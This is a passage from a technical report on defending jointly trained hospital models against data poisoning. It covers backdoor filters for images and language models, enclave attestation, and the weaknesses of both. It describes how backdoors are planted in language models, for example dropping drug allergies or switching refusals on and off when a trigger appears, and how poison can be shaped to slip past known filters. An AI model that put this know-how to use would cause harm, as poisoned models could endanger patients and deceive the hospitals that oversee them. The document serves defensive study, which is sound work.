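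The comparison has to be separate for each hospital and, where the records allow it, for each patient group, because overall accuracy can hide a loss in one group. In CelebA, accuracy for blond men fell 14 points while the overall figure did not change. Small groups also need enough held-out images to give a meaningful result. With 50 children held out and a model that is right 80% of the time, chance alone can move the score by about 11 points in either direction. Each extra model costs roughly 1.1 times as much as an unfiltered run, so a full set of comparisons could double the hospitals' bill.

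### What to report about the deletions

Reporting how many images the program deleted from each hospital would help explain an odd result, but it could also look like an accusation. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) discusses this risk for systems that train on several owners' private data with cryptography instead of enclaves. It traces a wrong prediction back to the data owners responsible and avoids releasing scores for individual records, which could reveal whether a given person's data was in the training set. The paper warns that false accusations could have legal consequences for innocent owners, so it aims for a low false positive rate even when that means catching fewer attackers.

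A deletion count is much weaker evidence than a trace from an actual misclassification. In the scanner example, the honest hospital would have lost over a third of its "clear" images and the compromised one hardly any. The hospitals could agree in advance to release only per-class totals and to give each hospital its own count privately. A hospital told it had lost 2,000 images could then check its own files, which its staff are allowed to view, but it would need the list of deleted files to know where to start. That list would also show an attacker at the hospital exactly which poisoned images the filter had caught.

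## Filtering training data for language models

Both 2018 filters process a data set one class at a time, but text for a language model usually has no classes. Suppose the five hospitals also want a model that writes summaries and letters. Each supplies 200,000 pairs of an instruction and a good response, and the enclave fine-tunes an existing language model on all one million pairs. An attacker at one hospital has altered 250 pairs so that the model leaves drug allergies out of a summary whenever a certain phrase appears in the notes.

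These pairs have no labels that sort them into groups whose members should look alike. A language model also produces a vector for every token, so the program must choose which of several hundred vectors represents a text. The poisoned behaviour is harder to recognise than a wrong label, because the 250 summaries may not share a single word. Other backdoors change the tone of a reply, switch refusals on or off, or put a security flaw into code that otherwise works.

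### How few poisoned texts are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data can backdoor language models of very different sizes. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports experiments on 72 pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and every setting was repeated with three seeds. A poisoned document held up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the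 trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, which were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" measured an attack's success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as visible damage. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

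The hospitals' job is closer to the team's fine-tuning experiment. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

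Souly and colleagues leave open whether behaviours subtler than gibberish need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a separate test with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

For the hospitals, 250 poisoned examples in a million is a poison rate of 0.025%. At that rate, the spectral lemma requires the clean and poisoned averages to be about 155σ apart, against 11σ for the X-rays. The filter might still work, since it has worked at shorter distances than the lemma requires, but 250 examples add little to the variance of a million. Poison 20σ from the clean average would be obvious to anyone who knew which direction to check, but it adds only 0.1σ² of variance along that direction. If clean texts spread even 6% less in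 that direction than in their widest one, the top singular vector points somewhere else, perhaps along the difference between long and short letters. K-means has a similar problem, since by the earlier rough calculation it would split off the poison only if the distance were more than about 51σ.

The filters are harder to use on pretraining data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the study was trained on about 260 million of them, so roughly one document in a million was poisoned and the lemma requires a distance of about 2,500σ. The filters would also need a preliminary model, which would double the cost of the most expensive stage of training.

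### Substitutes for classes

Splitting the training data into smaller groups raises the poison's share of its group, provided that all the poison falls in the same group. The table assumes that the hospitals' texts cover 20 equally common tasks, such as summaries and referral letters, and that all 250 poisoned pairs come from one hospital and one task. Spectral signatures deletes 375 texts from each group, which is 1.5 times an upper bound of 250 poisoned texts.

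| Grouping | Texts per group | Poison's share of its group | Distance in the lemma | Texts deleted in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 155σ | 375 |
| By hospital | 200,000 | 0.125% | 69σ | 1,875 |
| By task | 50,000 | 0.5% | 35σ | 7,500 |
| By hospital and task | 10,000 | 2.5% | 15σ | 37,500 |

Even the finest grouping deletes only 3.75% of the texts, whereas scoring each hospital's X-rays separately would have deleted 45% of the X-rays. Narrow groups are practical for a large text collection because the attacker needs a fixed number of examples and the defender has many more than it needs.

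*Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) ran spectral signatures on a whole code dataset at once, using one to five singular vectors. This approach needs no extra information and suits uniform data. In mixed data, the directions of greatest variation will mostly reflect topic, language and length.

The filter can group texts by the hospital that contributed them. The program already knows which hospital's key decrypted each text, so this grouping requires no extra computation and can't be wrong. The texts in each group also share a house style, but they still cover every task.

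The main argument for grouping texts by task type is that many backdoors affect only one kind of request. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) uses the same idea to audit finished models. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on a list of candidate tasks and ranks the tasks by how much the model's next-token predictions have changed. The evaluation covered 216 poisoned models from two model families. Comparing hidden states or attention activations located the poisoned task no better than comparing predictions. The method examines a model and not its data, but the hospitals could use it to decide which task's texts should get the largest removal budget. They would need reliable task tags, and an attacker can spread poison over several tasks.

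The program can also group texts by the similarity of their representations, which requires no tags. If the poisoned texts form their own cluster, a filter that scores each cluster separately will find nothing unusual inside it. The program then has to treat small clusters as suspicious, which risks removing rare but legitimate kinds of letter.

### One vector for each text

Keeping every token's vector would take terabytes for a million texts, so the program needs a rule that yields one vector per text.

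Averaging over all tokens is stable and covers the whole text, but it dilutes a short trigger or a small change in the response. Averaging over the response alone avoids some of that dilution and seems better when the poison changes what the model leaves out or how it phrases things.

In GPT-style models, which read from left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. But that vector mainly serves to predict the next token, and it may keep little trace of a phrase 400 tokens earlier. Ending every text with the same marker at least makes the vectors comparable.

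For refusals, the first token of the response is a natural place to look because the model has to start complying or declining there. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used this position in a case study of a model with a backdoor that made it obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. It joined the vectors from every layer end to end, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a layer. With 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, that gives 131,072 numbers per text, or 262 GB for a million texts at two bytes per number. The first token is a poor choice for detecting a security flaw that appears halfway through a function.

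When the program uses a single layer, most researchers choose a late one. The hospitals can compare these rules by planting several kinds of poison in public texts, as with the X-rays. One kind should be an omission like the attacker's.

### The filters on code and short texts

Early tests on code gave mixed results. According to *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reached a high detection rate with spectral signatures on simple code models, but a test on code completion went badly. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two systems that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer, one using GPT-2, an early language model, and the other an older design called Pythia. The attack inserted lines into ordinary code files that chose an insecure option, such as a weak encryption mode. The researchers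 then ran spectral signatures and activation clustering on the last hidden state, and gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by supplying the attacker's own files as examples.

Activation clustering caught 73% to 100% of the poisoned files but also flagged 34% to 88% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures caught 39% to 100% and flagged 18% to 90%. The best single result, for spectral signatures on the older system, caught every poisoned file but flagged 17.8% of the clean ones. The filters probably did poorly because a poisoned file is almost entirely normal code. These are old models, so the exact rates matter less than the risk that filters can miss a few altered lines in a long text.

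Short texts are easier to filter. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, proposed CUBE, a method similar to activation clustering. It uses HDBSCAN instead of k-means, which finds dense regions without requiring their number in advance. For each label, CUBE keeps the largest cluster and deletes everything else.

The researchers tested CUBE on film reviews, hate speech and news articles, with 10% of each set poisoned and four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. On the news articles, attack success fell from 82–100% to below 6% for all four triggers. On the film reviews it fell to 16–46%, but even removing every poisoned review would have left it at 12–32%, because a clean model also misclassifies some of the altered sentences. CUBE failed completely only against rare-word triggers in the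 hate-speech data, where the attack still worked every time, probably because the program kept the cluster containing the poison.

CUBE does little at lower poisoning rates. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it on the same film reviews with 0.3% of the set poisoned, which is about 21 sentences. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by only 2 to 6 percentage points, and the strongest still worked 92% of the time. Twenty-one points are probably too few to form their own dense region. The result also suggests that 100 poisoned documents left after filtering may not be safe, even though 100 were too few in the pretraining study, because the number an attacker needs depends on the model, the trigger and the behaviour.

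### Choosing the number of directions

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examined how the filter's settings affect models that summarize code in one sentence. The experiment tested each of 28 settings against nine attacks, for 252 runs, and retrained a model after each filtering. The attacks used three kinds of trigger, each at 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set, and taught the model to give the same false summary whenever the trigger appeared.

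Studies on code usually score examples along the top ten singular vectors instead of one and delete 1.5 times as many examples as are assumed to be poisoned. Another setting did better in six of the nine attacks. In the most extreme case, at a 5% poison rate, the attack success rate after filtering was 100% with the usual setting and 4.3% with the best one.

The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attacks worked 98% of the time on average after filtering with one to three directions, and 11% of the time with ten to fifty. This fits the variance argument, since rare poison is more likely to show up in the tenth direction than in the first. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty. An engineer who expects about 250 poisoned examples in a million should use many directions.

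The study also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion weights, at a 1% rate. Going from 10 directions to 50 halved attack success for two triggers, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. Attack success stayed at 100% for the third trigger, a fixed piece of code. Such round percentages are probably each based on only a handful of test cases.

Poison made up a tiny share of the filtered data in every run. The reported figures imply that the filter removed roughly 96% of the poison for the first two triggers and 91% for the third, yet some backdoors still worked. Across the main experiments, how well a model was protected correlated only weakly with the share of poison caught (0.31, where 1 is perfect) and much more strongly with the purity of the remaining data (0.76). For the hospitals, catching 96% of the planted poison in a calibration run would be misleading reassurance,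 because the result that matters is how the retrained model responds to the planted trigger.

### Gradients instead of representations

A gradient describes how a model's weights would have to change to fit an example better. Since 2024, several filters have used gradients from a model that has not yet trained on the suspect data, so they don't need a preliminary training run.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, built a filter called GraCeFul. For each example, it computes the gradient of the output layer, the last set of weights, which turns a hidden state into a prediction for every word in the vocabulary. It compresses the gradient to 32 numbers with a transform similar to the one in JPEG images, then divides the whole data set into two clusters and deletes the smaller, so it doesn't need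 classes. The researchers also adapted CUBE to Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and a set of factual questions. CUBE stopped three attacks entirely but lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

Like k-means, GraCeFul always finds two clusters. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran it on four clean question-answering datasets in *GradSentry*, and it kept only 52% of one dataset and 79% on average.

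GradSentry, their own method, scores each example separately:

1. Compute the gradient of the output layer for the example and keep an eighth of its rows and columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum.
3. Calculate the entropy of the 16 shares, which is high when they are nearly equal, and divide by its maximum so that the score lies between 0 and 1.
4. Plot the distribution of scores, put the threshold in the valley between the low and the high peak, and delete everything above it. If there is no valley, use 0.7.

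With only four singular values, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 0.12, and four equal shares would score 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example reinforces a few directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one must also encode the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

The table shows reported results on Llama-2-7B with 10% of each set poisoned. The figures for clean data deleted from the poisoned sets are calculated from the reported scores and averaged over four kinds of trigger. The last column comes from separate runs without poison.

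| Data | Poison caught | Clean examples deleted, poisoned set | Clean examples deleted, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | about 9% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 100% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 100% | about 0.5% | 0.6% |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90% of the training set, and no attack worked afterwards. It depends heavily on the choice of layer. With a layer from the middle of the network, the automatic threshold flagged every example, including the clean ones.

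These results may overstate how well the method works, because all the attacks taught the model to add the same phrase with a malicious link to an otherwise correct answer. The output layer's gradient is a sum of one rank-one term per predicted token, so a three-token answer can have at most three nonzero singular values and can score no more than 0.40. Adding a dozen unexpected tokens raises that limit, so GradSentry may partly be detecting the length of the added phrase. The hospitals' summaries run to hundreds of tokens, and clean ones might also score high. A summary that leaves out an allergy is still plausible, so it is unlikely to produce an unusual gradient in a model that has never seen the poison. Zhao and colleagues did not test omissions, refusals or flawed code, and they say that pretraining needs further study.

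At 250 in a million, the poison would be 40 times rarer than in the rarest test. Each example's score depends only on that example and the model, so rarity shouldn't hide the poison. But 250 scores would form no visible peak, and the program would probably fall back on the fixed threshold. If it deleted clean texts at the same rates as in the last column, the hospitals would lose between about 600 and 106,000 of them to remove 250 poisoned ones. Losing 600 would hardly matter, but losing 106,000 would matter if they were mostly the longest and most complicated cases, and nobody can look through them to find out.

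The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model of this size, or roughly 6 to 14 hours for a million texts on one GPU outside an enclave. It would replace a preliminary LoRA run, the kind of training that confidential mode slows most. But handling examples one at a time also gives the GPU little arithmetic per kernel launch, so the hospitals should measure the method's speed in confidential mode before counting on it to save time.

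## What attestation proves about the filter

With either filter, the hospitals receive a finished model, a few deletion counts and an attestation report. The counts are useful only if they come from the program the hospitals approved, and the report is the evidence that they do. How much the report proves about the filter depends on which files and settings the engineer fixed before launch.

### From launch to the data keys

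Before any machine starts, the engineer gives every hospital the source code, and each hospital builds the disk image and computes the fingerprint that the processor should later report. The build must be reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same image. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security review of the enclaves that run AI features on WhatsApp messages, reports that outside reviewers could not reproduce the image. Hospitals that could not reproduce theirs would be approving a fingerprint without knowing which program it stood for.

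The launch then goes as follows:

1. The host starts the confidential VM, and the processor hashes the VM's initial memory. Chen and colleagues, who designed Citadel++, point out that this memory typically holds only the virtual firmware, which loads everything else. An operator could install new software afterwards without changing the report.
2. Citadel++ closes this gap with measured direct boot. The firmware carries hashes of the operating system's kernel, its start-up files and its start-up options, and compares them with what it loads. A Linux feature called dm-verity checks the program's own files in a similar way. An access policy removes remote logins, and the processor puts the policy's hash in its report.
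3. The GPU starts, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Some of the certificates that link the chip to NVIDIA arrive through the driver, so, as Gu and colleagues explain, the verifier inside the VM replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
4. Each hospital sends a fresh random number, which must reappear in the reports. Without it, an operator could replay an old report from an honest launch. Trail of Bits rated the lack of such a guarantee at WhatsApp as high severity.
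5. A hospital that finds the expected fingerprints encrypts its data key so that only this VM can open it.

The CPU and GPU checks have to be linked. Intel notes that the CPU enclave establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data between them, so a GPU report alone is weaker evidence. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard for Microsoft's Azure cloud, covers cases where the key holder must verify that the CPU, the VM and the GPUs belong together before releasing the keys.

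The program must also stop if the GPU check fails. According to NVIDIA, the driver in confidential mode accepts no work until either the attestation software or a user manually turns on a "ready" setting. The hospitals should confirm in the source code that the program stops when the check fails, since nothing else forces it to check.

A key service can run these checks for all five hospitals. In Citadel++, this service runs in its own enclave, which the data owners attest first. It releases keys only to components that run the expected code with the agreed session settings, then discards the keys, so nobody can start a second session on the same data without asking the owners again.

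### What the fingerprint has to cover

The fingerprint covers files, but a filter's behaviour also depends on its settings. The table lists the items the hospitals need to fix in the measured image, and what a dishonest operator could do with each one if the program read it from the host at run time.

| Item | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Filter code | Substitute a filter that deletes nothing |
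| Poison bound, removal budget or threshold | Set it too low to catch the poison, or high enough to wipe out one hospital's images |
| Layer | Choose an early layer, where the trigger may hardly show |
| Preliminary model's architecture and schedule | Choose a network too small, or a run too short, to learn the trigger |
| Seeds | Repeat the job until the filter happens to miss the poison |
| Library versions | Load an altered numerical library |
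| Rule that the final run uses only the filtered set | Filter one copy of the data and train on another |

Suppose the program reads its removal budget from a file on the host, so that the hospitals can adjust it without rebuilding the image. They agree to remove 2,250 images per class, but the operator changes the number to 150. The fingerprint stays the same, so all five hospitals release their keys. The program trains the preliminary model, scores every X-ray, deletes 150 images from each class and trains the final model on data that still includes at least 1,350 poisoned images. Every signature is genuine, but the report proves nothing useful about the filter. The total of 300 deletions might not look odd, because nobody knows how much poison to expect.

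Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's system loaded configuration files after the measurement, so their contents could change without affecting the fingerprint. heise online's *Writing Help* adds that an attacker could have injected code this way, and that the system at first had no security checks on its GPUs. Meta fixed most of the critical problems before launch.

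The simplest remedy is to build the settings into the image. If the hospitals want one image for several jobs, they can put the settings in a separate file and include its hash in the access policy, which the attestation report covers. They could also publish the hash. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the same WhatsApp system, describes a public log, run by Cloudflare, that records enclave images and hashes of the language model's prompts. A similar log of filter settings would make it hard for an operator to show different hospitals different versions.

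Seeds need more care because an operator could rerun the program until the filter fails. If a filter misses the poison in one run out of three, an operator who can try ten seeds has a 98% chance of finding one that lets the poison through. An operator working with the attacker could identify such a run by testing each finished model with the trigger. To prevent this, each hospital can send a random number along with its data key, and the measured program can combine the five numbers into a seed. One-time key release stops the operator from running the program again.

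The fingerprint does not cover the data. Encryption stops the host from altering an X-ray, but the host controls the disk and could withhold files. Leaving out 10,000 clean "clear" images would raise the poison's share of that class from 5% to 7.5% and could change how the clusters split. Each hospital should send a list of file hashes with its key, and the program should stop if any listed file is missing.

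At the end, the program can hash the list of images it kept, the settings and the final model's weights, and request a second report containing the hash. Intel's and AMD's reports both have a 64-byte field for this purpose. A hospital can then check that the model it receives came from this run. To link the filter to the final run, somebody still has to confirm in the source code that the training loop reads only from the kept list.

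### What a valid report leaves open

The attestation report would be equally valid if the filter had deleted 1,500 X-rays of children instead of 1,500 poisoned images, or if the preliminary model had never learned the trigger. To show that the filter works, the hospitals have to test it with planted triggers and public data.

Attestation also cannot show that the data are trustworthy. It can show that a file arrived unaltered from a registered hospital, but a compromised annotator's labels are already wrong before the file is encrypted. Because all the hospitals can inspect the code, a dishonest one can study it.

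It is also not certain that the GPU received every command as sent. Gu and colleagues warn that a hostile host could alter the unencrypted message-queue headers described earlier to reorder, repeat or drop the driver's control messages, partially compromising integrity. They did not show that this could change a calculation unnoticed, and a dropped message seems more likely to crash the job. The program can still guard against this with a simple check that it scored as many images as it loaded.

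### Whether a second run would delete the same X-rays

Rerunning the filter and comparing deletions may not verify it, because two honest runs can delete different examples. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 32-bit floating-point numbers common in training, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Thousands of GPU threads can add their results in a different order each time, and training carries the small differences from one update into the next, so two preliminary models trained with the same seed can end up with different weights.

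These differences matter most near the cut-off. Suppose the filter ranks all 1,500 poisoned images first in both runs and fills the rest of its 2,250-image budget with clean ones. If it chose the clean images almost at random, the two runs would share only about 20 of those 750, so just 68% of the images deleted in one run would also be deleted in the other. The true overlap would probably be higher, since an X-ray that is an outlier for one model tends to be an outlier for the other. Activation clustering can vary more, because a different split can change whether a whole cluster is deleted.

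If a checker tolerates small differences between honest results, a dishonest operator can hide manipulations within that tolerance. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a related problem, where a company must prove that it added privacy-protecting noise during training. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculation, and a CPU enclave repeats a random sample of it. Even honest results from the two differ slightly, so the protocol tolerates small discrepancies but limits their running total.

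For the hospitals, a 5% tolerance on a budget of 2,250 would let an operator swap 112 images unnoticed. In one experiment described earlier, about 32 poisoned images were enough to keep a backdoor working.

The better solution is to use the deterministic settings already suggested for comparing the two modes, which remove the disagreement between runs but usually slow the computation somewhat. Repeated runs on the same GPU model with the same libraries should then match exactly. For an audit, the hospitals could release their keys again and compare the hash of the new deletion list with the original hash. A match would show that the result is repeatable, but the filter could have made the same mistakes in both runs.

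Confidential mode restricts profiling, so watching the GPU is not an alternative. Profiling works in NVIDIA's separate developer mode, CC-DevTools. According to NVIDIA's slides, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, the driver follows the same paths in this mode as in the protected one, but the protections are off. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, so the engineer can use it for the rehearsal on public X-rays but not for the real job. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* rule out profiling tools such as Nsight on older eight-GPU servers in their protected mode. The only detailed record of the real run is therefore the program's own log, so the hospitals should review the logging code as carefully as the filter.

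### Training Witnesses and other proofs of training data

The hospitals might want evidence about the final run that does not depend on their having read the training loop correctly. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that lets developers prove which data a language model was trained on. It works like this:

1. Before and after each update, the system records short summaries of the weights and of the optimiser's running averages, along with a hash of the batch of data.
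2. It signs each record and links it to the one before, so that nobody can change an earlier record without breaking the chain.
3. An unpredictable draw then selects about 1% of the updates. The system recomputes those from the declared batch and compares the results.

If a trainer cheats in k updates, the chance that the draw misses all of them is 0.99^k, which is 37% for 100 updates and under 1% for 500. If the operator slipped 32 deleted images back into the hospitals' final run of 30 epochs, with 256 images per batch, the images would affect about 880 updates, and the chance that the draw misses all of them would be about one in 7,000.

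Queries to the records can also show that a given example was in the training data or that it was absent. The hospitals want to confirm the absence of each deleted X-ray. Liu and Sharma report that their system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory for a model with two billion weights on two GPUs. The relative overhead could be higher for the hospitals, because the system does some of its copying while GPUs exchange data, and their job uses only one GPU.

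The method covers training but not the filter's decision about what to delete. Its practical version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or modify. Running the program inside the enclave would replace that assumption with hardware protection, though nobody seems to have published a test of the combination. Anyone who held both the records and a patient's X-ray might be able to find out whether the X-ray was in the training set, so the hospitals should keep the records private.

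The main alternatives compare as follows:

| Method | Evidence | Main drawback for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave attestation | Which program started, on what hardware | Depends on complete measurement and careful code review |
| Training Witnesses | Which batches went into each update | Does not cover the filter; tested on language models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Mathematical proof that the training followed the rules | Very slow, and tied to particular model designs |
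| Statistical tests of the finished model | Signs that the model learned from the declared data | Often miss extra, undeclared data |
| CPU enclave checking ordinary GPUs | Random samples of the GPU's work | The GPU's operator can see the images |

Zero-knowledge proofs convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of such proofs at over 1,000 times, even for models with only 10 million weights. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model of that size. ResNet-18 is about as large, and the hospitals' final run has fewer than 6,000 updates, so proving the run might take only a couple of hours if the system could handle the network's design and batch size. Such proofs are worth investigating for a small classifier but not for a language model.

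### Attacks on attestation itself

All of this assumes the processor's signature is trustworthy. Gu and colleagues cite many flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs, including a 2026 attack that leaks data from TDX through performance counters on a neighbouring core. Manufacturers fix many such flaws with firmware updates, so each hospital should check the firmware version in the report as well as the fingerprint. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system did not check the AMD version in the report against the processor's certificate.

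Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, university researchers showed that a cheap circuit board placed between a processor and its memory modules could defeat the protection of current server chips. These chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker who records the traffic can match repeated patterns and work out secrets, in some cases including the key that signs attestation reports. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand attacks that require this kind of physical access. NVIDIA likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU, but an attacker who can forge the CPU's report does not need to attack the GPU.

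An attacker could open up a server anywhere, extract its key and use it on another machine to sign a false report for an unprotected VM. The hospitals would see the right fingerprint and send their data keys. heise online describes this risk at WhatsApp, where the check did not tie a report to processors that Meta controlled.

The hospitals can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from processors that their cloud provider confirms are in its own buildings. They would then have to trust the provider's physical security and staff, and attestation was meant to remove that need. Hosting the server at one of the five hospitals would be no safer, because the other four would have to trust whoever had access to the machine, and the attacker is inside one of the hospitals.

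## Poison designed to evade a filter whose code is known

The hospitals release their keys only after reading the filter's source code, so an attacker at one of them can read it too. The attacker knows the architecture, the layer, the threshold and the removal budget before sending any data. Because anyone can rebuild the program, the attacker can also run it on public X-rays with different kinds of poison and see which get through.

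An attacker who knows a filter's settings can easily defeat some of them by adding more poison. If activation clustering flags only clusters that hold 10% of their class or less, the attacker can escape by mislabelling about 3,200 X-rays instead of 1,500. If spectral signatures deletes 2,250 images from each class, an attacker who poisons 2,500 images in one class will have 250 left, even if the filter ranks every poisoned image as more suspicious than every clean one. A smaller amount of carefully designed poison can also pass as clean.

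### Secret and random settings

The random numbers that the hospitals send with their keys can determine other settings besides the training seed. Each hospital would first send its list of file hashes, so nobody could change their data afterwards. The code and the list of possible settings would stay public, and the program would include the values it drew in its final report. The hospitals could verify the run almost as well as before, but they would have to rehearse every setting on the list instead of one.

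The program should draw the order of the training examples this way, because in the extreme case an attacker can create a backdoor just by reordering the data (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*).

Choosing the other settings at random is less useful. A random layer helps only if the poison stands out at some layers and not at others, and in that case the program could score several layers instead. One pass through the preliminary model produces the activations for all of them, although deleting every image flagged at any layer would remove more clean images.

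A random threshold can even make the filter worse. Suppose poison makes up 12% of a class, and the program flags clusters below a size limit drawn uniformly at random between 8% and 20%. It would flag the poison two times in three, while a fixed limit of 20% would flag it every time.

Keeping the settings truly secret would mean that one party picks them, publishes only their hash before the run and reveals them afterwards. The hospitals could then check the settings only after the program had used their data, and the party that picked them might be the attacker.

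Secrecy may not protect much. Cinà and colleagues explain that attackers who don't know a model can train a substitute on similar data, and that attacks built on the substitute often work on the real one. An attacker inside a hospital has 10,000 X-rays to train a substitute on. Their survey recommends evaluating defences against an attacker who knows everything, which is a sensible assumption for the hospitals too.

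A defense whose rules are public can still work if its checks are unpredictable. In Jia and colleagues' method, a client repeats randomly chosen stretches of training at several cloud providers and compares the resulting weights. When half of the providers inserted their own backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of them, and it held up against several attackers who knew exactly how it worked. But it catches only dishonest trainers. If the data were poisoned, every honest provider would train on the same bad X-rays and return similar weights.

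### Poison that blends in

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether poison has to stand out in a model's representations. They designed two attacks. Adaptive-Blend overlays a faint picture on the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches.

Like TaCT, both attacks leave the correct labels on some of the images with the trigger, which moves the representations of poisoned and clean images closer together. In the hospitals' data, some marked pneumonia X-rays would keep the label "pneumonia". The attacker also uses weak, varied triggers in the training data and saves the full-strength trigger for attacking the finished model. This recovers some of the effectiveness the attack loses by keeping correct labels, and it scatters the poisoned images' representations, making them less likely to form a cluster.

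Narcissus, a clean-label attack in the *ASSET* experiments, adds imperceptible noise to images that already belong to the target class, and the network learns this noise as readily as the real features of the class. Altering 25 images, or 0.05% of the whole set, was enough for an attack success rate of 99.7%.

The table shows how much of the poison each method caught on CIFAR-10. The adaptive attacks each used 150 mislabelled images, 0.3% of the whole set and about 3% of the target class. The ResNet-20 results come from the evasion study, the next two columns from the same team's paper on confusion training, and the last column from *ASSET*.

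| | Adaptive-Blend, ResNet-20 | Adaptive-Patch, ResNet-20 | Adaptive-Blend, ResNet-18 | Adaptive-Patch, ResNet-18 | Narcissus, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no filter | 76.5% | 97.5% | 84.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Caught by spectral signatures | 13.3% | 10.0% | 51.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Caught by activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Caught by SPECTRE | 6.9% | 0% | 90.2% | 77.8% | 0% |
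| Caught by confusion training | – | – | 96.2% | 96.0% | 0% |
| Caught by ASSET | – | – | – | – | 92.0% |

On ResNet-20, the spectral-signature filter deleted 225 images from the target class, but only 15 to 20 of the 150 poisoned images were among them. Deleting 225 images at random would have caught about seven. After retraining, the Adaptive-Patch attack still succeeded 93.1% of the time and Adaptive-Blend 62.0%. Activation clustering deleted nothing in these tests, so the hospitals would have seen the same report as for clean data.

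The small amount of poison explains part of this failure. Qi and colleagues ran a control with the same patches but no correctly labelled images. Spectral signatures caught 62.7% of that poison and SPECTRE caught 94.7%, so the new design did defeat those two filters. Activation clustering caught none of the poison with or without the correctly labelled images. With an ordinary blended trigger, it caught none of 150 poisoned images but 85.3% of 300, which suggests that it does poorly on small amounts of poison even when nobody is trying to evade it.

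The correctly labelled images that help the poison evade the filter also weaken the backdoor. In the Adaptive-Blend tests, the attack success rate fell from 89.0% with no such images to 56.5% with 450. The attack also becomes easier to detect as the amount of poison grows, and with 1,000 mislabelled images it had lost much of its advantage.

The results also depend heavily on the network. SPECTRE did far better on ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many weights as the ResNet-20 in these tests, but it still caught none of the poison from either adaptive attack on traffic signs. Size does not fully explain the differences. Against Adaptive-Blend, spectral signatures caught 59.3% of the poison with VGG-16 and 3.3% with MobileNet-V2. If the program had picked one of the evasion study's three networks at random, it would have caught about a quarter of the poison on average.

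A filter that missed a fifth of the poison could still stop the attack. With ResNet-18, SPECTRE left about 33 of the 150 Adaptive-Patch poison images in the data, and the attack success rate on the retrained model was 1.1%. The correctly labelled images carrying the trigger probably also stayed in the data, where they would have taught the retrained model to ignore the trigger.

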